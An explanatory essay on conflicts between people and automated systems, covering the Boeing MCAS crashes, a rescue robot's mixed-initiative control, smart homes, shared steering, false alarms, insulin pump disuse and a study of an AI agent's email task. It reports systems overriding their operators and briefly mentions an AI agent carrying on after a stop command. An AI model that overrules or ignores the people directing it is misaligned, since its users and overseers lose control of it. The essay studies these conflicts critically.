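That part was the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing whose angle tends to raise or lower the aircraft's nose. Pilots adjust, or trim, it with electric switches on the control wheel. The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, rose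 too high.

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. On flight 610 the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout, so the software responded as if the aircraft were about to stall when it was not. Indonesian investigators found that a workshop had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair and that nobody had noticed.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the sequence based on preliminary findings. Soon after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS trimmed it down again, and they countered that too. The flaps were then extended again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off because it works only with the flaps retracted. The pilots could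 not have learned this from their manuals. Once the flaps were retracted again, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered each input until the last few, which they countered only in part.

Two features of the design made the repetition dangerous, and the first was the reset. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any moment with their trim switches, so they appeared to have final control. But releasing the switch also reset the software, so if the sensor still read high, MCAS commanded the nose down again five seconds later.

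The other was that each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, whatever its position at the time. Suppose each command moves it 10 units and the crew reverses nine. After ten rounds, the stabiliser is 10 units out of place, even though the crew has responded every time. The FAA explains that once enough of this movement had built up, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

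### What the pilots had not been told

The pilots were fighting MCAS, a system that was missing from both their manuals and their training, and they had no procedure for false angle-of-attack data, FlightGlobal reports from the Indonesian inquiry. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was meant to be standard on the MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

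The same aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, with a different crew. They too countered several nose-down inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. Investigators thought that the next crew might not have known of the trouble, which would have made it harder to anticipate.

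The previous crew escaped because they stopped countering each input and disabled the system's control of the stabiliser. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that any crew would do this promptly. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but none of the other effects of a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews of the three affected flights, two of them fatal, responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed.

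That second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157 people. Its crew did set the cutout switches, after two nose-down inputs. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and the cutout had disabled their electric trim as well as MCAS. Shortly before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were on again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more. An override that stops a conflict may therefore still leave the person to deal with its effects.

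### How Boeing changed the system

The redesign changes each part of the loop. MCAS now compares both sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. If the disagreement persists for a set time, the wider trim system that includes MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight, as Aviation Today (2020) reports. MCAS can act only once each time it detects a high angle of attack. The pilots' trim switches no longer reset it, and it can act again only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle. The software also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column alone.

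The last change limits the stabiliser's final position, however many commands the system gives. A limit on each command would still have allowed twenty small movements to add up. The FAA also required that safety after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The original assessment had assumed that crews would act quickly enough.

The design of MCAS explains only part of the accident. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* describes nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report, including weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, checklist work and communication that had already appeared in training. An investigator said all nine had to coincide for the crash to happen. The loop can still be blamed, since several of the other factors mattered only because MCAS kept acting.

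### Two experiments with a rescue robot

MCAS had false information about the aircraft, but a system with accurate sensors can also start a conflict if it misidentifies what the person is trying to do. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) report encountering this problem while testing an arrangement meant to help.

The robot had two levels of autonomy. The operator could drive it with a joypad, or click on a map and let it find its own way. Under operator-only switching, only the operator could change the level. Under mixed-initiative control, software could also change it in either direction, and the operator and the software could override each other.

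The software judged performance by speed. A route planner worked out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected stood in the way. The error was that ideal speed minus the actual speed, smoothed so that a brief pause did not count for much:

new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × old average

In the first version, the software switched levels when the average error passed 0.07 metres per second. A stationary robot produced the maximum error of 0.1, so an average that started at zero would cross the threshold at the twentieth update. This version switched far too often in a small pilot test. Chiou and colleagues replaced it with one that graded the error as small, medium or large and switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing. They reasoned that a reversing robot was probably backing out of a corner.

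Sixteen people tried the new version in a simulated maze. At certain points artificial noise disrupted the robot's navigation, and at others the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects. Operators finished in 374 seconds on average when both they and the software could switch, and in 419 seconds when only they could. They also rated the workload lower with shared switching, at 33 compared with 44 on a standard questionnaire. When only the software could switch, they took 392 seconds and rated the workload lowest, at 29.

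This result is weak evidence for shared authority. The operator-only figures came from the same people seven months earlier, so some of the gain may be due to practice. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per trial, and none for four of the sixteen people, so there was little opportunity for conflict.

In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search three areas on one floor of a university building. They looked for hazard signs and "victims" (a toy meerkat counted as alive, a teddy bear as dead), then marked their finds on a floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with its laser, and the wireless signal was poor in one office. Each person did the search three ways, in varying order, which removed the problem of the seven-month gap.

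| | Joypad only | Operator switches | Operator and software switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Workload rating | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Level switches per trial | none | 9.08 | 15.08 |

Operator-only switching was significantly faster than the joypad alone. Mixed-initiative control, in which the software could also switch, was not significantly different from either, but it led to many more switches, a statistically significant increase. Of the average 15.08 switches, the software made 3.42 and the operators made 11.66, about two and a half more than operators made when only they could switch. That increase is roughly what one would expect if operators were reversing most of the software's switches, although averages cannot show which switches were reversals.

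### Why the robot and its operators clashed

Chiou and colleagues attribute these conflicts to a difference in goals. The software was built on the assumption that the operator wanted to reach the centre of each office by the planned route. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or drove slowly through the narrowed doorway. The robot was then no longer approaching its recorded goal at the ideal speed, so the software registered poor performance and switched to autonomous driving. The operator, who had not finished, switched back. Participants said that they generally trusted the software and that some of its switches made sense, but that it was intrusive at times and kept them from driving freely.

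The design assumed that the operator would be willing to give up or accept control when the software decided, and that whoever received control could correct the problem. Both assumptions fail when the operator is reading a sign, because they do not want to give up control and autonomous driving towards the centre of the room cannot help with reading it.

The more switches the software made, the longer people took (r = .681). Chiou and colleagues suggest that conflicts may have slowed people down, or that the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already doing badly. Longer trials could also simply have left more time for switches. With 12 participants, the data cannot separate these explanations, and the diagnosis of control conflict rests more on what the operators did and said than on the correlation.

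After each switch, the software had to wait a couple of seconds before it could switch again. This is less time than it takes to read a sign, and conflicts still occurred. MCAS waited five seconds, which did not prevent conflicts either. A pause gives the person time to act but gives the system no new information, so the system repeats its mistake when the pause ends.

### An online smart home

Halvachi and colleagues studied how conflicts affect people's trust in a system and their willingness to use it, whereas the robot study measured time and workload. They also asked whether the damage depends on the level of autonomy. They built a simulated living room in a web browser, where participants used a virtual phone to operate the lights, television, fan, air conditioning and blinds, then filled in a questionnaire.

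The experiment had 16 versions (4 × 2 × 2), which varied the home's level of autonomy, how often it intervened and how much conflict a session contained. The home only obeyed commands (level 0), offered information and suggestions (level 1), acted if the user confirmed (level 2), or acted without asking or telling the user (level 3). It intervened either once or twice in a session or at least five times. Each session contained either at most one weak conflict or several conflicts.

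Halvachi and colleagues report a sample of 324 people, but they removed responses that were too fast or contradictory. Their statistics and table of participants imply that 128 people remained, an average of eight for each version. The table below gives each effect size as a partial eta squared, the same measure as for the nuclear crews. The figures are calculated from the published test results as F × df₁ / (F × df₁ + df₂), where df₁ and df₂ are the two numbers in brackets after F. For the level of autonomy and trust, F(3,112) = 5.95 gives 17.85 / 129.85, or .14.

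| Factor | Effect on trust | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | .14 | .07 |
| Conflict intensity | .04 | .06 |
| Frequency of intervention | .02 (not significant) | .00 (not significant) |
| Level and conflict intensity combined | .16 | .07 |

Conflicts lowered trust from 6.30 to 5.70 on a combined score, and acceptance from 4.24 to 3.76. The bottom row matters more for choosing a level of autonomy, because it shows that the effect of conflict depended on the level. People trusted the fully autonomous home about as much as the one that only carried out commands when there were few or no conflicts, but significantly less when there were several. Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts reduce trust more at higher levels of autonomy, and suggest that a home should leave more control to its users when conflicts are likely.

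The results are less consistent than this conclusion suggests. People trusted the home least when it only made suggestions, whether or not there were conflicts, and accepted it most when it asked for confirmation. In one version, the home that made suggestions displayed a warning about energy use every 30 seconds, which may explain much of the lower trust. It is also unclear how a conflict could arise at level 0, where the home only follows commands.

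Other limits come from the method. The volunteers were young, mostly male and comfortable with technology, and they judged the home after a few minutes. The instructions also warned them that the home might refuse some commands. They did not have to live with the results of being overruled, whereas in a real home the same conflict would recur every evening. Halvachi and colleagues claim validity only for their simulation and similar tasks. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people judge a system more harshly when it conflicts with them, but its effect sizes should not guide the design of a real system.

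### Shared control or traded control

The robot's operator and software took turns controlling it, and the conflicts were over whose turn it was. One proposed remedy is shared control, in which person and system do the same task at the same time. In traded control, one of them does the task while the other waits or watches. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978. In a car, shared control usually means that a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel while the driver also steers. The driver feels which way the system would steer and can follow the force or push against it without switching the system off.

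In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink continue an argument they had held in front of students for ten years. Abbink defends shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink argues that as long as the driver has to catch the system's errors, the driver should never leave the task. Continuous forces on the wheel show what the system is doing and where it is having difficulty, much as a rider feels a horse hesitate. The driver can then respond by reflex, without first noticing and interpreting a warning. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over reacted too late. The system can also sense the driver's forces on the wheel, so it could learn from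 the driver's corrections and plan a path that the driver will resist less.

De Winter replies that sharing control still allows human error and brings little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers strayed on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of a narrow lane with shared steering and 8.7 centimetres without it. With shared steering they also drove faster, at 113 rather than 106 kilometres an hour, which may cancel the benefit. Shared control also creates conflicts. If the system plans to overtake while the driver means to stay in lane, the two push the wheel in opposite directions. Software that predicts the driver's intention would reduce these conflicts, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong. In research on cars already on the market, drivers had relatively little trust in lane-keeping systems that apply force to the wheel, partly because the systems were uncomfortable.

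He bases his argument on a calculation from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in 1%. With sole control, it would have 10 collisions in 1,000 emergencies. If it shared control with the driver, there would be 55 when it pushes the wheel hard and 228 when it pushes gently, because drivers sometimes resist a correct manoeuvre or fail to complete it.

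The calculation has a serious gap because it counts only real emergencies. MCAS did its damage by responding to an emergency that did not exist. A car that swerves for imaginary pedestrians adds collisions during ordinary driving, which is nearly all driving, and the driver can't correct the swerve if the car has disconnected the steering wheel. The figures support giving the system sole control only if false alarms are very rare.

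Abbink would leave emergency braking out of the dispute because it acts only in the last moment before a crash, when no driver could do better. De Winter objects that this discards the best counterexample. Both have a point, since emergency braking shows that taking control from a person can be right, but under conditions that most driving does not meet.

Petermeijer accuses both of choosing convenient evidence. He adds a test-track study that ran the same steering software under traded and shared control, and guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Under traded control, drivers took over, which turned the automation off. Under shared control, they could steer wider without turning it off, but had to push against the wheel. Both are annoying, but drivers preferred shared control. He also notes that there is little evidence that keeping hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive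 to the road.

His compromise depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a quiet motorway, where the system can warn the driver well in advance, he favours trading control. Where the system's limits are unclear and the driver may have to correct it at once, he favours sharing control. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to steer alone. The ranking is a hypothesis with no measured boundaries, and he expects the range for traded control to widen as the technology improves. The ranking also fits the robot, whose software did well in a maze it could interpret and badly in offices where people did unplanned things.

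### Rules that prevent or settle conflicts

Shared and traded control both need a rule for conflicts between the person and the system. A workable rule specifies which one prevails, how long that decision lasts, and what the system must confirm before it acts again. The systems in this section had such rules, even where nobody had thought of them as rules.

| System | Who wins | For how long | What must hold before it acts again |
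|---|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS | The pilot | Until five seconds after the pilot stops trimming | One sensor reads high |
| Redesigned MCAS | The pilot | Until the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack | Both sensors agree, and the angle is high again |
| Rescue robot | Whoever switched last | A couple of seconds | Progress is poor and the robot is not reversing |
| Smart home at level 3 | The home | The whole session | Nothing about the user's wishes |
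| Emergency braking | Usually the car | The last moment before a crash | A crash is about to occur |

The person should normally win, because the person usually knows the goal and the system has to guess it. The smart home is wrong to overrule someone to save a little electricity, since waiting would do almost no harm. Emergency braking is a justified exception. Petermeijer points out that an imminent crash is fairly easy to detect, that hard braking is nearly always the right response, and that braking does little harm compared with the crash. The driver also has no time to brake. The case for letting a system overrule someone is weak if any of these conditions is missing, as with MCAS, which lacked reliable detection.

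When a driver and a system share control, the maximum force the motor can apply determines who prevails if they disagree. A motor that pushes harder prevents more of the driver's mistakes in an emergency, but the driver may be unable to overpower it when the system is wrong. Designers should therefore set the maximum force with the weakest likely driver in mind.

How long an override lasts should depend on events. A fixed timer can run out while a person is still reading a sign, or keep the override in place after they have finished. An override that never expires would also be a mistake, because the robot's software is most useful when the operator has left the robot idle to do another job. The redesigned MCAS can activate again only after its software detects that the old condition has ended and a new one has begun. A smart home could leave the lights alone until the person who turned them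 on has left the room, and the mail assistant could leave an invoice in the inbox until its owner has replied to it.

Before acting again, the system should also treat the reversal as information about what the person wants. Suppose the robot has stopped making progress and its software puts the chance that the operator is busy elsewhere at 80%, and the chance that the operator is inspecting something at 20%. It switches to autonomous driving, and the operator takes control back within seconds. Suppose that one busy operator in ten would do this, and nine inspecting operators in ten. The chance that the operator is inspecting something is now:

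(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%

If the operator does it again and the same odds apply, the figure rises to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but with almost any plausible numbers, a quick reversal is strong evidence that the operator is paying attention and wants something else. The robot's software discarded that evidence and measured speed again.

Chiou and colleagues propose predicting the operator's goal as one remedy. They also suggest letting the operator and the software negotiate, so that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre can refuse a handover and the software can insist if the situation is critical. Negotiation takes time, so it suits a robot in an office better than an aircraft near the ground. When there is no time to negotiate, a limit on the system's total effect is safer, because it works even if every inference the system makes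 is wrong. An AI agent that carries on after a stop command needs such limits too.

The mail assistant's rules are easy to write. When the owner and the assistant disagree, the owner's decision stands. A correction to one message holds until the owner deals with that message. After two or three similar corrections to invoices from one sender, the assistant stops filing that sender's invoices and asks once whether the rule should change.

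## Frustration and disuse

When an owner and a mail assistant keep moving the same invoice back and forth, the owner can stop this by switching the assistant off. The invoice then stays in the inbox, but the assistant no longer files newsletters either. This is disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. They also blame what they call abuse of automation, which is automating whatever is possible and leaving people the rest, a practice Bainbridge had already criticised. It is hard to predict who will disuse a system, because trust, workload and risk all affect the decision, these factors interact, and people differ widely.

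### When switching off is a mistake

Switching a system off is sometimes sensible. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a rational decision-maker as someone who relies on an aid whenever doing so brings more gain or less loss than working without it. By this standard, refusing an aid is disuse only if the aid would have helped. To identify disuse, an evaluator needs to know how well the system performs, how well the person performs without it, and how much work the system demands, none of which can be inferred from the number of people who have quit.

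Some of their experiments compared the person's performance with the system's. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three quarters of a second each, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Software also gave an answer, which the students saw only after giving their own. At the end, each student chose whether their own answers or the software's would count in ten randomly drawn trials, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct one. Even among students who had learned that the software did far better than they had, 81% chose their own.

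In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored software that had made half as many errors as they had. This counts as disuse, but the students lost little by it. If a student is wrong about 20% of the photographs and the software about 10%, ignoring the software means one fewer correct answer in ten, a loss of 50 cents in coupons. Some students may have thought it was worth 50 cents to have their own work count.

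The pattern reversed when students saw the software's answer before giving their own. They answered wrongly in 27% of the trials where the software was wrong, but in only 13% of those where it was right, so they more often relied on it too much than too little. The comparison is indirect, because one experiment measured the answer to each photograph and the other measured a single choice at the end, but it suggests that the same software can lead to misuse or disuse depending on when people see its advice. An owner may accept too much of an assistant's draft if they read it first, or may not read it fairly if they have already written a reply.

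### Trust and self-confidence

When Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to justify their choice, 23% wrote that they did not trust the software as much as they trusted themselves. Lee and Moray had found in the early 1990s that people tend to choose manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the machine, and automatic control when it does not. Trust alone is therefore a poor predictor of which they will choose. An owner may think the assistant writes good replies to complaints and still write every reply personally, believing their own are better.

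The owner may be wrong to think their own letters are better, either because they underrate the assistant or because they overrate themselves. A record of the assistant's successes would correct only the first mistake. Even accurate information about both doesn't always change people's choices. The students at Fort Sill had figures for their own performance and the machine's, and most still chose to rely on themselves.

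Lee and Moray's participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, which participants could run by hand or leave on automatic, and one subsystem failed from time to time in either mode. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, some participants preferred manual control and others automatic, and few switched within a session, even after a failure. Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, had predicted that trust would drop sharply after a failure and recover slowly, so people might have been expected to switch to manual control after each failure and switch back later. Perhaps people compare their trust in the automation with their self-confidence mainly when they decide how to start, and then stay with that choice. If so, there would be few chances to correct a bad first impression of a system.

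Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Someone can trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust differs between a system's functions. If an assistant sends a customer one very bad letter, an owner whose trust has high functional specificity stops it only from sending letters, while an owner whose trust is less specific also stops it from filing newsletters.

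### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the mail assistant also warns of fraudulent messages. One message in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the assistant detects 99% of those but also raises an alert for 5% of the honest ones. Its maker could truthfully advertise 99% detection. The share of alerts that are real is:

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.00099 / 0.05094, or about 1.9%

Fraud is so rare that if 5% of honest messages trigger an alert, false alerts far outnumber real ones. An owner who receives 100 messages a day gets about five false alerts daily and a real one about every ten days. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who balance false alarms against missed hazards without considering how rare the hazard is.

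The table shows what happens over 100,000 messages if the maker cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5%.

| | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds detected, out of 100 | 99 | 99 |
| False alerts | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| Alerts to check for each fraud found | about 51 | about 6 |

Catching more fraud would hardly help. Even if the assistant caught every case, only 2% of its alerts would be real at the higher false-alarm rate.

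The last row of the table also helps to distinguish disuse from justified rejection. If checking an alert takes one minute, the owner spends about 51 minutes for each fraud found. That is worth the time if a single fraud could empty the company's account, but not if the frauds are harmless. An owner who ignores the alerts when the account is at risk is disusing the assistant. The fact that 98% of the alerts are false explains this behaviour but does not justify it.

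A stricter detector usually raises fewer false alarms but misses more real hazards. Suppose the stricter version detects 90 of the 100 frauds. If the owner reads one in five alerts from the first version and four in five from the stricter one, they catch about 20 frauds with the first and 72 with the second. The reading rates are invented, but Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods that reached the same general conclusion. It found that the best setting for the detector alone was not the best setting for the detector and the person together.

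Bliss and colleagues found that telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn to ignore an alarm. This remedy suits an alarm that deserves more attention than it gets. If an alarm is wrong 98% of the time, telling people so might confirm what they already suspect.

### Insulin pumps that people stopped using

Automated insulin pumps provide some of the best field evidence on disuse, because the devices record when people use them. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood glucose. High glucose from too little insulin damages the body over the years, and too much insulin can make glucose fall dangerously low within hours. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the pump's background flow of insulin every few minutes. The system is called "hybrid" because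 the user still has to enter meals.

The first such system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US regulator approved in 2016. It had a manual and an automatic mode, and staying in automatic mode took a good deal of work. Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* tells users to enter the carbohydrates in each meal and to calibrate the sensor with a blood test at least every 12 hours. The pump also prompts users for more blood readings when it needs them to enter or stay in automatic mode. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) puts the total at about four to six finger pricks a day.

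The review *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the system after 12 months, and 30% of children after six months. The main reasons were technical problems such as sensor error alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibration and finger pricks.

The figure for adults comes from *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019), though its 79 participants were aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and the share then stayed between 33% and 35% for the rest of the year. Of the 26 people who had stopped at 12 months, 16 blamed the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. The 33% overstates disuse to some extent because it includes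 people who stopped because they couldn't get sensors, not because they chose to.

Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) describes the study behind the figure for children. Ten young people stopped using the system in the first three months and another 18 in the next three. Twenty-one of these 28 also stopped wearing the glucose sensor, which is useful even without the automation. Frustration with the automation may have led them to give up the sensor too, like the owner who switches off the newsletter filing because of a bad letter. But they may have disliked the sensor from the start.

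In other groups, a smaller share of users stopped. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) describes 71 children followed at a hospital in Perth, ten of whom (14%) stopped using the system. Nearly all the children had worn a glucose sensor before, and staff regularly reviewed the pump data with each family during the first four weeks, either of which could explain the lower figure. The limbic, a medical news site, reports on another group in which 20% stopped within a year and a further 9% used the system only occasionally.

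### Did the people who stopped lose out?

Doctors judge these systems partly by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. In the study that Healio reports, time in range rose from 50.7% to 56.9% over six months, a gain of about an hour and a half a day. In Perth it rose from 59.8% to 65.6%. In both places, families used automatic mode less over time even though it seemed to help.

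Time in range omits much of what the families cared about, so this apparent disuse may be a sound choice. Of 38 families who answered a questionnaire in Perth, 32 said glucose control had improved. When asked what they liked least, 12 named frequent exits from automatic mode and ten named alarms that disturbed their sleep. Twelve disliked no longer being able to follow their child's glucose remotely, which many could do with their previous sensors. A parent who wakes three times a night for an extra hour in range may reasonably decide that the system isn't worth using.

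The averages also don't show what people who quit would have gained by continuing. In *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, Nefs (2022) thinks some people make well-informed decisions against these systems, while many others miss out on benefits unnecessarily. That seems a fair reading, though nobody has measured how large each group is.

### The later pump

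Medtronic's next system, the 780G, does more automatically. When glucose was high, the 670G only adjusted the background flow of insulin, whereas the 780G also gives correction doses. Users can set its glucose target as low as 100 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 120 on the 670G. It also hands control back to the user less often. According to a 2020 conference report in The Hospitalist, the 780G stays in automatic mode even when glucose is very high, and leaves it mainly when the sensor stops working or needs changing.

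According to Timothy Bailey, a diabetes specialist quoted in The Hospitalist, regulators at first saw the older pump's exits as a safety feature because they regarded ordinary manual treatment as safe. They later recognised that automatic treatment was generally safer, and let the newer system have fewer exit rules. A handover to manual control is a safe default only if the person can do the job at least as well as the system at that moment, which someone asleep or in an exam usually can't.

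The table compares the share of time people spent in automatic mode. The FLAIR trial gives the fairest comparison, because each participant used both the 670G and the newer algorithm, for 12 weeks each, in random order. Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022) analysed user-uploaded data in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*.

| Source | System | People | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
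| Healio | 670G | Children and young people | 65.5% in the first month, 51.2% at six months |
| Vijayanand and colleagues | 670G | 52 children | 78% at four weeks, 63% at six months |
| FLAIR trial, in Boughton and Hovorka | 670G | 113 people aged 14–29 | 75% |
| FLAIR trial, in Boughton and Hovorka | Algorithm of the 780G | The same 113 people | 86% |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 780G | 4,120 users | 94.1% |

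In FLAIR, time in range was 67% with the newer algorithm and 63% with the 670G. NIDDK's *Testing next generation artificial pancreas device managing type 1 diabetes*, a summary by the US government institute that funded the trial, puts the difference at about one more hour a day. Boughton and Hovorka say the newer system also produced fewer alerts and fewer exits, but they don't give counts. Da Silva and colleagues report 0.9 exits a week for the 780G in ordinary use, 0.5 started by users and 0.4 by the system. The Hospitalist reports a separate trial that found 1.3 exits a week, significantly fewer than with the 670G.

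The 94.1% figure is too favourable, because Da Silva and colleagues observed each user for only 54 days on average and their anonymised data could not show how many people had quit. In the study of young people on the 670G, 18 of the 28 who stopped did so after the third month, so a 54-day study would have missed most of them. Most of Da Silva's team also worked for Medtronic. FLAIR's difference of 11 percentage points, from 75% to 86%, is a better estimate of the improvement, at least for teenagers and young adults.

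Time in automatic mode is also an imperfect measure of what users want, because it falls both when a person switches the mode off and when the pump exits it by itself. A pump with fewer rules for exiting will spend more time in automatic mode even if its users feel the same about it.

FLAIR also doesn't isolate the effect of the level of autonomy. The 670G and the early 780G used the same model of sensor, so a better sensor can't explain the difference within the trial. But three other things changed together: the correction doses, which give the system more to do; the adjustable target, which gives the user more say; and the exit rules, which now cause fewer handovers. Any one of these changes could have produced the improvement. Comparisons with other makers' pumps are even less informative, because many of those pumps use factory-calibrated sensors.

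The results count against the idea that people abandon a system mainly because it does too much, since the pump that people left on was the one that did more. Most complaints about the 670G concerned the work it left to users and the times when it handed control back. Results from another device suggest that this work matters more than the level of autonomy. That device delivers two hormones and doesn't need users to announce meals, so it is more autonomous than either Medtronic pump, but it requires two pumps and two sensors. Kadiyala and colleagues report that 10 of 79 adults stopped using it during a one-year trial, although it kept their glucose in range 80% of the time.

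People who assemble their own systems from open-source software seem to keep using them. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, 15 participants (3%) said they had stopped within six months. Another 62 stopped sending data for unknown reasons, so the true figure is between 3% and 14%. These users could change almost any setting, which may be why they continued. They were also willing to build a medical device, so they were unlikely to give up because of a few alarms.

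### Losing control when the results improve

Workload explains only some of the frustration. Nefs describes people who found it hard to leave the algorithm alone even when it was working well. Users have to give it some room to respond to rising or falling glucose at its own pace, so those used to intervening at once have to hold back and watch. This was especially hard for people who had controlled their diabetes well and set themselves high standards, while people who had struggled described adapting easily and gaining a lot. This fits Lee and Moray's finding, since successful self-management gives people good reason for self-confidence.

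However, some early studies of first-generation systems found that people with poor glucose control at the start used automatic mode less. The two results may reflect different obstacles. People who manage their glucose well may resent giving up control, while those who manage it badly may be unable to keep up with the calibrations and prompts. In Perth, glucose control at the start did not differ between those who stopped and those who continued, but only ten people stopped, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

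Some users leave the system on but do not hand over control. They win the control conflict by entering carbohydrates they have not eaten, so that the pump delivers more insulin. Nefs suspects that this is more common than doctors realise, because patients are reluctant to admit it. These people look like satisfied users in the pump's records because they spend nearly all their time in automatic mode.

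Psychologists study a related feeling, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing something through one's own action. One way to measure it is to ask people to judge the time between an action and its result, which they tend to judge as shorter when they feel that they produced the result. Berberian and colleagues used this method in 2012 with a simulated aircraft task. As automation increased, participants judged the intervals to be longer and reported less control, even when the automation made no mistakes. The finding helps explain why automation that works well can still be unpleasant to use, though a change in perceived time is weak evidence that someone would switch a device off.

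In a 2012 study, Kim and colleagues had people with spinal cord injuries operate an assistive robot arm manually or with the robot doing most of the work. The automatic mode took less effort, but people were more satisfied with the manual one, so a designer who considered only effort would choose the wrong level of autonomy for them. Someone who depends on others for many daily tasks may find that picking up a cup under their own control is worth the effort.

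People may be more willing to use an automated system if they have even a little control over its output. Dietvorst and colleagues study algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. In experiments they published in 2018, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference.

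Nine of the 38 Perth families complained that they could not adjust the 670G's glucose target. The 780G offers a choice of targets, a similarly limited form of control, and its users chose the lowest setting about half of the time. Because other things also changed, it is impossible to say whether having this choice made them keep the pump on. Mistakes also mattered less in the forecasting experiments than they do with insulin, since a slightly worse forecast cost someone a few cents. A mail assistant is closer to the forecasts in this respect. An owner who can change the greeting and one sentence of each draft may accept a tool that would be intolerable if it sent fixed text.

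### Delegation regret

AI agents raise the problem in a new form, because users may not know in advance what an agent will do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks were to look up a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on several questions.

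| | Email | The other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | 3.10 | 3.80 to 3.95 |
| Wish for the agent to ask first | 4.65 | 2.40 to 2.85 |
| Success of the result | 3.70 | 4.30 to 4.80 |

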